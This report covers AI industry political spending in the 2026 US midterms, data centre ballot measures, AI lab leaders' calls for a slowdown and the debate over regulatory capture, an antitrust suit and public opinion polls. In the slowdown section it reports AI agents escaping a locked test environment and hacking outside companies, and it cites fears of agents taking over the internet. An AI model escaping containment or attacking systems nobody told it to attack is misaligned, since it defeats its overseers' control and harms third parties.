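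Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building up a huge fund, punishing candidates who support unwelcome rules and rewarding allies in both parties. Even before it is spent, the fund can lead lawmakers to avoid a subject for fear of becoming targets.

Public First, which is separate from the British polling company of the same name, began a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. It wants stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to an associated non-profit, Public First Action, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. The gift could still free other donors' money for elections by covering the group's other costs.

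Meta, which owns Facebook, set up its own committees in 2025 to influence state elections, including the American Technology Excellence Project and another for California. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on state races. These races matter to AI companies because state legislatures have passed most American laws on AI so far.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, a record for the industry, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. This figure excludes state races, where Meta focused most of its effort. Levy (2026), in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*, reports that five technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres in 2026, almost 9,000 times what the super PACs spent on those seats.

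### The primary in New York's 12th district

The June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, drew more AI money than any other race. The seat is safely Democratic, so the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future, which was founded to prevent such state laws, made Bores its first target.

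The network spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge's total for the two networks is slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of their primary spending. Other groups' spending brought the outside money in the race to more than $40 million, making it the most expensive House primary of the year.

Leading the Future's best-known advertisements against Bores were about immigration. They attacked him for working at Palantir, a data company whose software helps the immigration agency ICE find people to deport. Bores replied that he had left in 2019 because of the company's work for ICE. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's donors, co-founded Palantir. The choice of subject suggests that the network's strategists did not expect Manhattan Democrats to turn against a candidate over his support for AI regulation.

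Bores, who supported regulation, finished second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, even though more AI money was spent for Bores than against him. Lasher had other advantages, including the support of the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, for whom he had once worked. Groups other than the two AI networks also supplied some $17 million of the outside money. It is impossible to say whether Bores would have won the primary without the attacks.

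Even if the attacks did decide the race, it is doubtful that the network gained from them, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future would have kept one advocate of regulation out of Congress only to get another. It may have cared more about warning legislators in other states that a bill like Bores's could bring $8 million of hostile advertising, but those legislators also knew that Public First might spend even more to defend them. Bores told The Intercept that he thought the money had drawn more attention to AI.

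### What the money bought in November

After the primaries, Leading the Future became much more cautious. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general-election races and still had $34 million in the bank. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance specialists told him the groups had noticed how unpopular the industry was. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

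The table shows some of the closer races in which the two main networks took part, using figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Candidate | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R), South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for her from American Mission and Building the Future | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (R), Montana 1st | $590,000 for him from American Mission | Lost |
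| Laurie Buckhout (R), North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for her from Leading the Future, in the primary | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz (D), Florida 25th | $260,000 for him from Think Big | Won |
| Scott Singer (R), Florida 25th | $857,000 for him from Public First's Republican arm | Lost |
| Rhett Marques (R), Alabama 2nd | $960,000 for him from Public First, in the primary | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts (R), Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for him from Public First's Republican arm | Won |
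| Gabe Evans (R), Colorado 8th | $600,000 against him from Public First | Lost |

Five of the six Republicans whom either network backed in these races lost, but Republicans did badly generally in 2026, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Apart from Ricketts, Public First's Republicans did no better than Leading the Future's, so the table is poor evidence that voters were choosing between light and strict regulation of AI.

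The super PACs' claims of success deserve even less trust. White's later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), explains how they inflate their records by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

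White's own headline figure also needs careful reading. She counted $74.7 million of crypto and AI money on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But the crypto industry spent about $64 million of the losing money trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from winning a Senate seat in Ohio. The AI industry lost much less because it had put less money at risk.

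In South Carolina the money may have hurt Graham's campaign. She had taken over her late brother Lindsey's Senate seat in July and said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers". Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website with that name. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reports that an advertisement from a group supporting Democrats claimed data centres were "bankrolling her campaign". The $4.8 million paid for messages supporting Graham, but it also gave her opponents evidence for their attacks. She lost by 4.4 points in a strongly Republican state.

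The races also show that the technology elite has no single position on AI regulation. In Manhattan and in Florida's 25th district, the two networks funded opposite sides. The donors did not divide neatly by industry either. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, funded You Can Push Back, a super PAC concerned mainly with AI regulation, which spent $977,000 helping the Democrat who went on to unseat Evans in Colorado. Andreessen, who argues that regulation benefits established companies, funded the other side.

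### Data centres on the ballot

AI runs in data centres, warehouses full of computers that use a great deal of electricity and often water for cooling. Few Americans had heard of them two years before the election. By the summer of 2026 they had caused disputes across the country, especially in rural areas, where developers look for large plots of land. In New Mexico, where Oracle and OpenAI are building a $165 billion complex called Project Jupiter, an environmental group challenged the state's permits for wells to supply it. Farmers and ranchers in the drought-stricken state shared its concern about water. Levy describes similar alliances between conservative farming communities and left-leaning environmentalists elsewhere. President Trump defended the industry, saying that if he were a mayor or governor he would want a data centre for the jobs and tax revenue.

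On election day, voters in 10 states decided dozens of local measures on data centres. *Data Center Doldrums*, a pollster's analysis (Lundry, 2026), counted 47 measures and found that the side wanting restrictions won 46, with 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes cast across all 47. By the election website Ballotpedia's count, that side won 40 of 41. In Wilmington, Ohio, the council rezoned about 546 acres for data centres in February. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote and overturned all four rezonings by about 80%, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

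The restrictive side did better when a measure asked directly about data centres. It averaged 81% of the vote in ten advisory votes on whether residents wanted them, and 51% in five measures that changed only procedures and never mentioned data centres. Its only defeat was on one of those five. In Harwood, North Dakota, 430 people voted, and about three-quarters of them turned down a proposal to make large industrial projects go through a public hearing and an independent review.

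These votes are not a representative sample of the country, since a town usually gets such a measure because a project is planned there or opponents have organised, and 260,000 votes is a tiny fraction of a national election. But national surveys also found majority opposition to local data centres. In the exit polls from NBC and CBS, 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community. CBS found that most Democrats (87%), independents (78%) and Republicans (62%) were opposed. An August survey of 1,000 adults by researchers at the University of Massachusetts, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), found 65% opposed. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, from late November, has the lowest figure.

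People who oppose a local data centre may not oppose AI, or even data centres elsewhere. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split evenly on data centres nationally, 40% to 40%, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. People often react the same way to prisons and rubbish dumps, even when they agree that these are needed.

### Whether the issue moved votes

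Within days of the election, commentators were arguing over whether it had been "the data centre election". Both sides could cite polls, largely because the polls asked different questions. Lundry compares several, including an OpenAI-funded survey of 1,952 registered voters by the firm TrueDot.ai. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan gave the lowest estimate at a webinar reported in Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

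| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in the vote for Congress | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres a "crucial" factor | About 25% |
| TrueDot, first half of sample | How much candidates' positions on data centres influenced the vote: "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Whether those positions influenced the vote at all | 33% said yes |
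| TrueDot | Data centres the most important issue | 3% |
| Buchanan's firm, Cygnal | AI as what drove the vote | 1% |

TrueDot divided its respondents at random, so the gap between 57% and 33% came from the wording alone. The first half had to say how much data centres mattered, which implied that they did, while the second half could first say that they hadn't mattered. Prompted questions about extinction have the same problem.

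Although OpenAI would presumably have welcomed a finding that voters cared little about data centres, an NBC poll in October also found that 3% considered them the top issue. OpenAI's funding could not by itself have created a gap between two random halves of the survey's sample. In NBC's exit poll, far more voters called government corruption (90%) and the cost of living (89%) crucial or major factors.

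Even 3% could matter in a close race, because each voter who switches parties changes the margin by two votes. If half of that 3% had switched from Republican to Democrat, the margin would have moved by three points. In South Carolina, Andrews would still have won without them. Many of the 3% had probably intended to vote Democratic anyway.

It is unclear from the results whether campaigning against data centres helped candidates. The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all done so, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Ohio's Senate race, Brown ran advertisements calling his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points. But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centres in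 their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with less to attack. Husted, for example, had sponsored a bill to stop data centres' costs from being passed on to households. Another possible explanation is that Democrats in difficult races were more willing to try the issue.

*How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports a Newsweek analysis which found that the members of Congress who most supported data centres were the most likely to lose their seats. Party affiliation could explain this pattern. Newsweek scored members' views on data centres from 1 for sceptics to 5 for boosters, and Republicans averaged 3.64 while Democrats averaged 1.97. Because Republicans lost across the country that year, the strongest supporters would have lost more often even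 if no voter had cared about data centres. A fair test would compare Republican supporters with Republican sceptics in similar districts.

NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) describes another poll, publicised by the advocacy group Climate Power, in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas. Voters can prefer a party's position on an issue and still choose a candidate for other reasons. The evidence best fits the view that data centres contributed to the Democratic victory, but less than prices, corruption and the war in Iran did.

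### What the donors wanted and what voters wanted

The two networks fought mainly over who should write the rules for AI developers and how strict those rules should be. Voters' complaints were more often about their own homes and wages. When TrueDot asked what worried people most about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills. Strain on the power grid and AI's harms each got 15%, and water use got 13%. In the Massachusetts survey, where respondents explained their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% mentioned their quality of life, including noise.

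People were unhappy about electricity prices before anyone campaigned on data centres. Consumer Reports found that about 80% of people who had lived in the same home for three years were paying more for power, and that one American in five had cut back on groceries to cover the bill. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bills. Lundry argues that data centres were the one part of the rising cost of living that people could see and vote against. Neither a single national standard for AI nor stricter safety tests would necessarily lower electricity bills.

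Texas Democrats also made data centres an issue of public money. James Talarico, who won the state's Senate race, wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that may cost Texas as much as $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters linked such tax breaks to the closure of their schools. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, called for a halt to new projects until legislators could pass restrictions.

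The donors' companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, disagree about safety rules, but both need enormous numbers of computers, so a town that bans data centres is a problem for both. Their campaign spending hides this common interest. A wealthy donor can sincerely want stronger protection against catastrophic AI and still disagree with the voters of Wilmington about data centres.

Jobs were the other main complaint. In Buchanan's focus groups, people described data centres as "soulless" buildings where nobody works. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who feared going into debt to train for careers that AI might eliminate. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thought that AI executives' own warnings about job losses had made these fears worse. If he is right, those warnings may have influenced voters more than the $79 million of super PAC money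 did.

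## The 2026 call for a slowdown and the charge of self-interest

While large sums of AI money were going into the midterm campaigns, the heads of four leading AI laboratories said publicly that their own industry was moving too fast. Critics replied that the executives wanted protection from competitors or a higher share price, and some of the laboratories' customers sued, alleging a conspiracy to deliver less. Each accusation can be checked against who gave the warnings, when they gave them, and what rules they asked for.

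### From the July letter to the November plan

On 4 June Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its code, and it became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models.

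A week later, on 28 July, AI company staff published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Willison (2026) later reported 1,324. They wanted the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed. OpenAI also endorsed the aim in a company statement, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

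In early September Jacob Coxon, who had researched AI training at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two senior colleagues who were staying at the company largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *We're living in an AI twilight zone* that Coxon's post had 142 million views within about two days and that members of Congress from both parties called for guardrails.

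On Saturday 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face hack, in which a large group of agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every leading company, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states, but he did not want to halt training. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for the other companies.

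Elon Musk, who now runs the laboratory SpaceXAI, endorsed the essay within about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed at half past twelve and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening, according to the timeline in Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.

Anthropic's lobbying looked less bold. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already under discussion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not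 precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) published a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked Congress for a law requiring companies to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block training or release. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of this wait as an experiment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

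The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

### Rules that small rivals cannot afford

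Regulatory capture means that firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage, for example by keeping out competitors. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who later helped to fund Leading the Future, accused AI companies of this in a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". He borrowed the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle, who pointed out in 1983 that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, while bootleggers liked having the legal shops closed. In Andreessen's version, people who sincerely fear AI provide the moral case for regulation, and executives use it to obtain rules that only their own companies can satisfy. In his account, this leaves a few government-approved suppliers protected from start-ups and free software.

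David Sacks applied the same reasoning to Amodei's November plan. Tests, audits and reports cost much the same whatever the size of the company, and in his words "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If these came to $20 million per model, they would add 1% to the cost of a model that took $2 billion to train, but would double the cost of one that needed a hundredth of the computing and so cost about $20 million. If the law covered both, small developers would give up or sell themselves to large ones.

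How much this matters depends on where the law sets its threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks objected to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations used to train a model. Leading models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. A cutoff near that level would spare most small firms, and New York's RAISE Act already avoids much of the problem by applying only to the largest developers. Exempting smaller models would reduce safety, though, because people can download some of them and strip out their safeguards.

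Other parts of the plan would mostly burden the leading companies. The waiting period applies to models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones, so the company in the lead would have to wait while its competitors caught up. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could erase much of a lead. A slowdown might still benefit a company that feared being overtaken or wanted to spend less on research.

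Anthropic's commercial interest is easier to see in its views on foreign and free competitors. That summer it did not sign a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. According to Willison, Anthropic said it had never advocated banning them, but it wanted a crackdown on large-scale "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Amodei also wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. There are security arguments for both policies, which would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

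A company seeking regulatory capture should also want a federal law that stops states from passing stricter ones and protects companies that obey it from lawsuits. Amodei rejected both provisions in November. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks himself prefers liability to an approval system.

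The October bill fits the charge of regulatory capture better than the November plan does, because the bill would have overridden some state laws. A public backlash came between the two, so the November position may be Anthropic's considered view or a retreat under public pressure. The requests its lobbyists make when Congress drafts a bill will be better evidence of its view than either the October bill or the November plan. OpenAI's record is also mixed. Brockman called for shared limits on AI in November, but he had earlier helped fund the super PAC network that fought state AI laws.

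Supporters of regulation also worry about capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks President Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Andreessen and Sacks, the best-known advocates of the charge, have interests of their own, because they are venture capitalists and venture capitalists fund small AI companies. Yandle's idea explains who supports a law but does not establish whether the law is good.

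### Whether alarm sells

Another charge is that frightening people about AI is a way to advertise it. On this view, a product that could end the world must be very powerful, which attracts investors, and its danger is a reason for only a few careful companies to build it, including the one giving the warning. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, from March 2026, called this message effective for fundraising but frightening for consumers. The article noted that Anthropic, whose chief executive argued for building powerful AI with strong guardrails before less careful competitors did, had raised $30 billion that February at a $380 billion valuation. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive who co-hosts a podcast about communication, said such talk was "part fundraising" and probably part ego.

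The warnings began before the companies had anything to sell, which suggests that self-interest is not the whole explanation. Musk gave his in 2014, before he helped found OpenAI. In February 2015, about ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. But Altman also had business in mind. He was running a firm that invested in start-ups when he wrote this, and in June 2015 he predicted that AI would probably destroy the world, but that "there'll be great companies" first.

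If self-interest explained their warnings, the leaders should also have sounded most alarmed when they most needed money. The record is contradictory. In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely showed in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* that the leaders had become more cheerful as their companies grew. Shortly before OpenAI's boardroom crisis in November 2023, Altman said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. His September 2024 essay on the future of AI didn't mention extinction. A month later, Amodei published a long essay on AI's benefits, partly to shed his reputation as a "doomer". In 2026, however, both men gave stark warnings while their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

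Investors' reactions are no easier to interpret. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay. A rise would be expected if the charge were true, but one morning's trading is thin evidence, and investors may have been relieved that the plan was so mild. EconoTimes noted that analysts at the investment firm Wedbush expected the plan to have little near-term effect on the company's revenue or its need for computers. Three months of alarm also failed to produce the valuation some had hoped for. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic might be valued at close to $2 trillion, but by late November it was worth about half that.

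Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. The delay seems to weaken the charge that he is frightening people to sell shares. However, reports that the sale was slipping towards 2027 had appeared a few days earlier, so he may have given up less than the announcement suggested.

The warnings also had obvious commercial costs. Several chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a popular movement to ban AI. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October, lawmakers and White House officials had come to see the industry's leaders as a political liability. Warnings that lead senators to propose outlawing the product are a risky form of advertising, though a company might accept that risk if it thought investors mattered more than voters.

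### What the chiefs of the largest companies said

In 2024, Lovely tested the claim that talk of extinction serves the technology industry. If it does, he reasoned, the people who run the industry's biggest companies should be repeating it. He collected their public statements and found that nearly all of them played down the danger or avoided the subject.

| Executive | Company | What he had said about the danger by late 2024 |
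|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | "Not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, even soon (2023) |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid (2016) |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | The idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped" (2018) |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | AI was "no different than how microwaves work" (2023) |
| Tim Cook | Apple | Called for regulation but did not answer a question about extinction (2023) |
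| Sundar Pichai | Google | Humanity could at some point lose control of the technology (2023) |
| Elon Musk | Tesla and xAI | Had warned of an existential risk for a decade |

This was one journalist's search rather than a systematic count, and another person might have classified some statements differently. A reader pointed out that Nadella had also called runaway AI "a real problem" if it ever happened. Still, the overall pattern is clear. Lovely also retells a story from Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* in which Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014, hoping to get him to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI, evidently because he thought alarm was bad for business.

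Obsolete's tally is good evidence against a conspiracy of the whole industry, but weaker evidence against the narrower charge that executives simply follow their own interests. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who builds AI, so it loses sales if they slow down. Meta had been giving away its models, which rules on dangerous models could have prevented. OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to models that they kept on their own computers. If executives do follow their interests, those at OpenAI and Anthropic should warn of danger and those at Nvidia and Meta should dismiss it, which is roughly what the tally shows.

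In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules and came close to becoming law. Their opposition is also some evidence against the capture charge, since companies that wanted strict regulation should have welcomed the bill, but it is limited evidence. The bill covered only very expensive models, so it would have given them little protection from start-ups.

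Since then the industry's leaders have become more alarmed. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI all want development to slow, and Anthropic has become one of the world's most valuable companies. Hassabis, Alphabet's chief scientist, represents Google's parent company. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, told Axios that there was "no path forward without regulation". But neither Hassabis nor Suleyman is the chief executive of his parent company, and people can want regulation without fearing extinction. Huang, whose company sells the chips, has complained that Americans' lack of trust in AI is helping China to get ahead.

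### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the leaders had endorsed Amodei's essay, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs argue the companies compete by improving their models, which subscribers pay for, so an agreement that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" gives customers less for their money. The plaintiffs say that antitrust law forbids such an agreement even when the aim is safety.

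The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They don't deny the danger either. Their lead lawyer said AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between self-serving companies determined how safe it was.

This argument has some legal support. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics stopped members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that rivals may not justify an agreement by claiming that competition is harmful, since that is a question for Congress. Amodei knew there was a legal problem and asked the government in his September essay for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety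 conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work, a remark Huamani also quotes. The plaintiffs could present this as a plan to coordinate without permission, but Altman may only have meant that each company could improve its own safety.

The facts fit an actual conspiracy less well. Cartels usually operate in secret, but the four men posted their views publicly. Their four similar statements within nine hours could reflect an agreement or separate responses to the same essay, and American courts require more than similar behaviour to prove a conspiracy. The plaintiffs also cite the July letter, whose signatories complained of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to help. That complaint describes companies that had not managed to coordinate. A working cartel should have slowed development at all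 four companies, yet two and a half months later VandeHei and Allen wrote that models were growing more powerful by the day. Anthropic's six-week delay is the clearest slowdown since the essay, and Amodei presented it as the company's own decision.

The lawsuit makes it harder to know what a sincere company should have done. On the night of 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they refused, he wrote, their call for a slowdown would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and it can expect to be sued if it coordinates a slowdown with them. A law that bound every company would solve both problems, but Sacks describes asking for one as regulatory capture.

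### Mixed motives, and people without a stake

A warning can be both sincere and useful to the person who gives it. A manufacturer of fire doors may lobby for stricter building codes both to sell more doors and because it has seen what fires do. An employee of a leading AI company told Lovely that he or she had discussed the subject privately with nearly everyone relevant, and that the concern about extinction was usually genuine. An anonymous insider is not a neutral witness, but Coxon's colleagues said much the same under their own names. One, Samuel Marks, wrote that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior employees probably know more about unreleased models and own more stock, so his observation doesn't show whether their greater concern comes from knowledge or financial interest.

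People with much less to gain share the fear. Yoshua Bengio, who never went to work for a big technology company, has warned of extinction since 2023. The typical researcher in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which Nolan cites, gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, the same as in the 2023 survey. The 2022 survey took place before ChatGPT was released, so no one could yet have used such fears to sell it. The companies' marketing therefore can't be the main source of the belief, even if they have used it since.

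Outside scientists' fears are less useful for judging regulation, because someone may agree with Amodei that AI is dangerous and still think his bill would favour Anthropic. To answer the charge of regulatory capture, Amodei needs people without a stake to support the particular rules he has proposed.

### The complaint that the plan is too weak

Some of the most detailed criticism of the November plan came from people who wanted it to go much further. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the response of the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that a pause is neither possible nor desirable. Lifland's group thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so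 the group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. The United States would resume research only if those talks failed, and then as slowly as it safely could.

The group also used its forecasting model to estimate how long Amodei's measures would delay AI progress. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout. The six-week training delay, which Amodei called "very substantial", would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers kept working during it.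 Lifland stresses that the estimates for the waiting period are very uncertain, and the model may slightly understate the effect of the training delay.

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability but calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei hopes competitors will copy Anthropic's good practices, and admits his strategy works best if the company leads. Mowshowitz objects that staying in the lead also makes everyone else go faster. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely.

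Sacks says the plan would crush small companies, and Lifland says it would hardly delay the large ones. They could both be right, because an audit that a start-up can't afford may take a rich company a few weeks. Mild rules might also protect the leading companies from harsher ones. In September, when Senator Bernie Sanders was trying to make the most advanced AI illegal, Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. On this view, the companies wanted light regulation that looked strict. That fits the October bill well, but it fits less well with Amodei's request that the government be able to block his own company's training runs.

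Lifland's group still supports the risk assessments, the outside testing and the embedded evaluators, and it wants the government to have the power to block models. It does not sell AI models and thinks Anthropic is going much too fast, so it has no obvious reason to protect the company from start-ups. Its support shows that people can want these rules for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's profits, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's own motives are pure.

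## American opinion in autumn 2026 and tests of which warnings persuade

Americans held more negative than positive views of AI both before and after the heads of the leading laboratories called for a slowdown in September 2026. Four of the five surveys that Roser compares for Our World in Data took place between March and July. Ipsos ran the fifth, for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, from 9 to 13 October. All five pollsters used probability samples of between 1,320 and 3,488 adults, so the differences between their results probably come mostly from the questions they asked.

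Only 9% chose the positive answer in Gallup's survey, as in Pew's, and both surveys offered a middle answer. Quinnipiac University's March survey offered no middle answer, and 34% chose more good while 55% chose more harm. Ipsos asked how strongly people felt, and 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society while 2% called it "extremely good". None of the five surveys found more supporters of AI than critics.

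In November 2021, when Pew first asked Americans whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life, about twice as many chose concerned as chose excited. By June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited, a ratio of nearly six to one. Part of the change may come from the wording. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as an example, which may have sounded harmless. Enthusiasm was already low in August 2024, when 11% were more excited than concerned.

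The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose back to 39% in May 2026, according to Gallup's surveys with Bentley University (Gallup, 2026). Young adults turned against AI most sharply, and Semafor reports that nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 now think it does more harm than good.

### Fear, trust and safety standards

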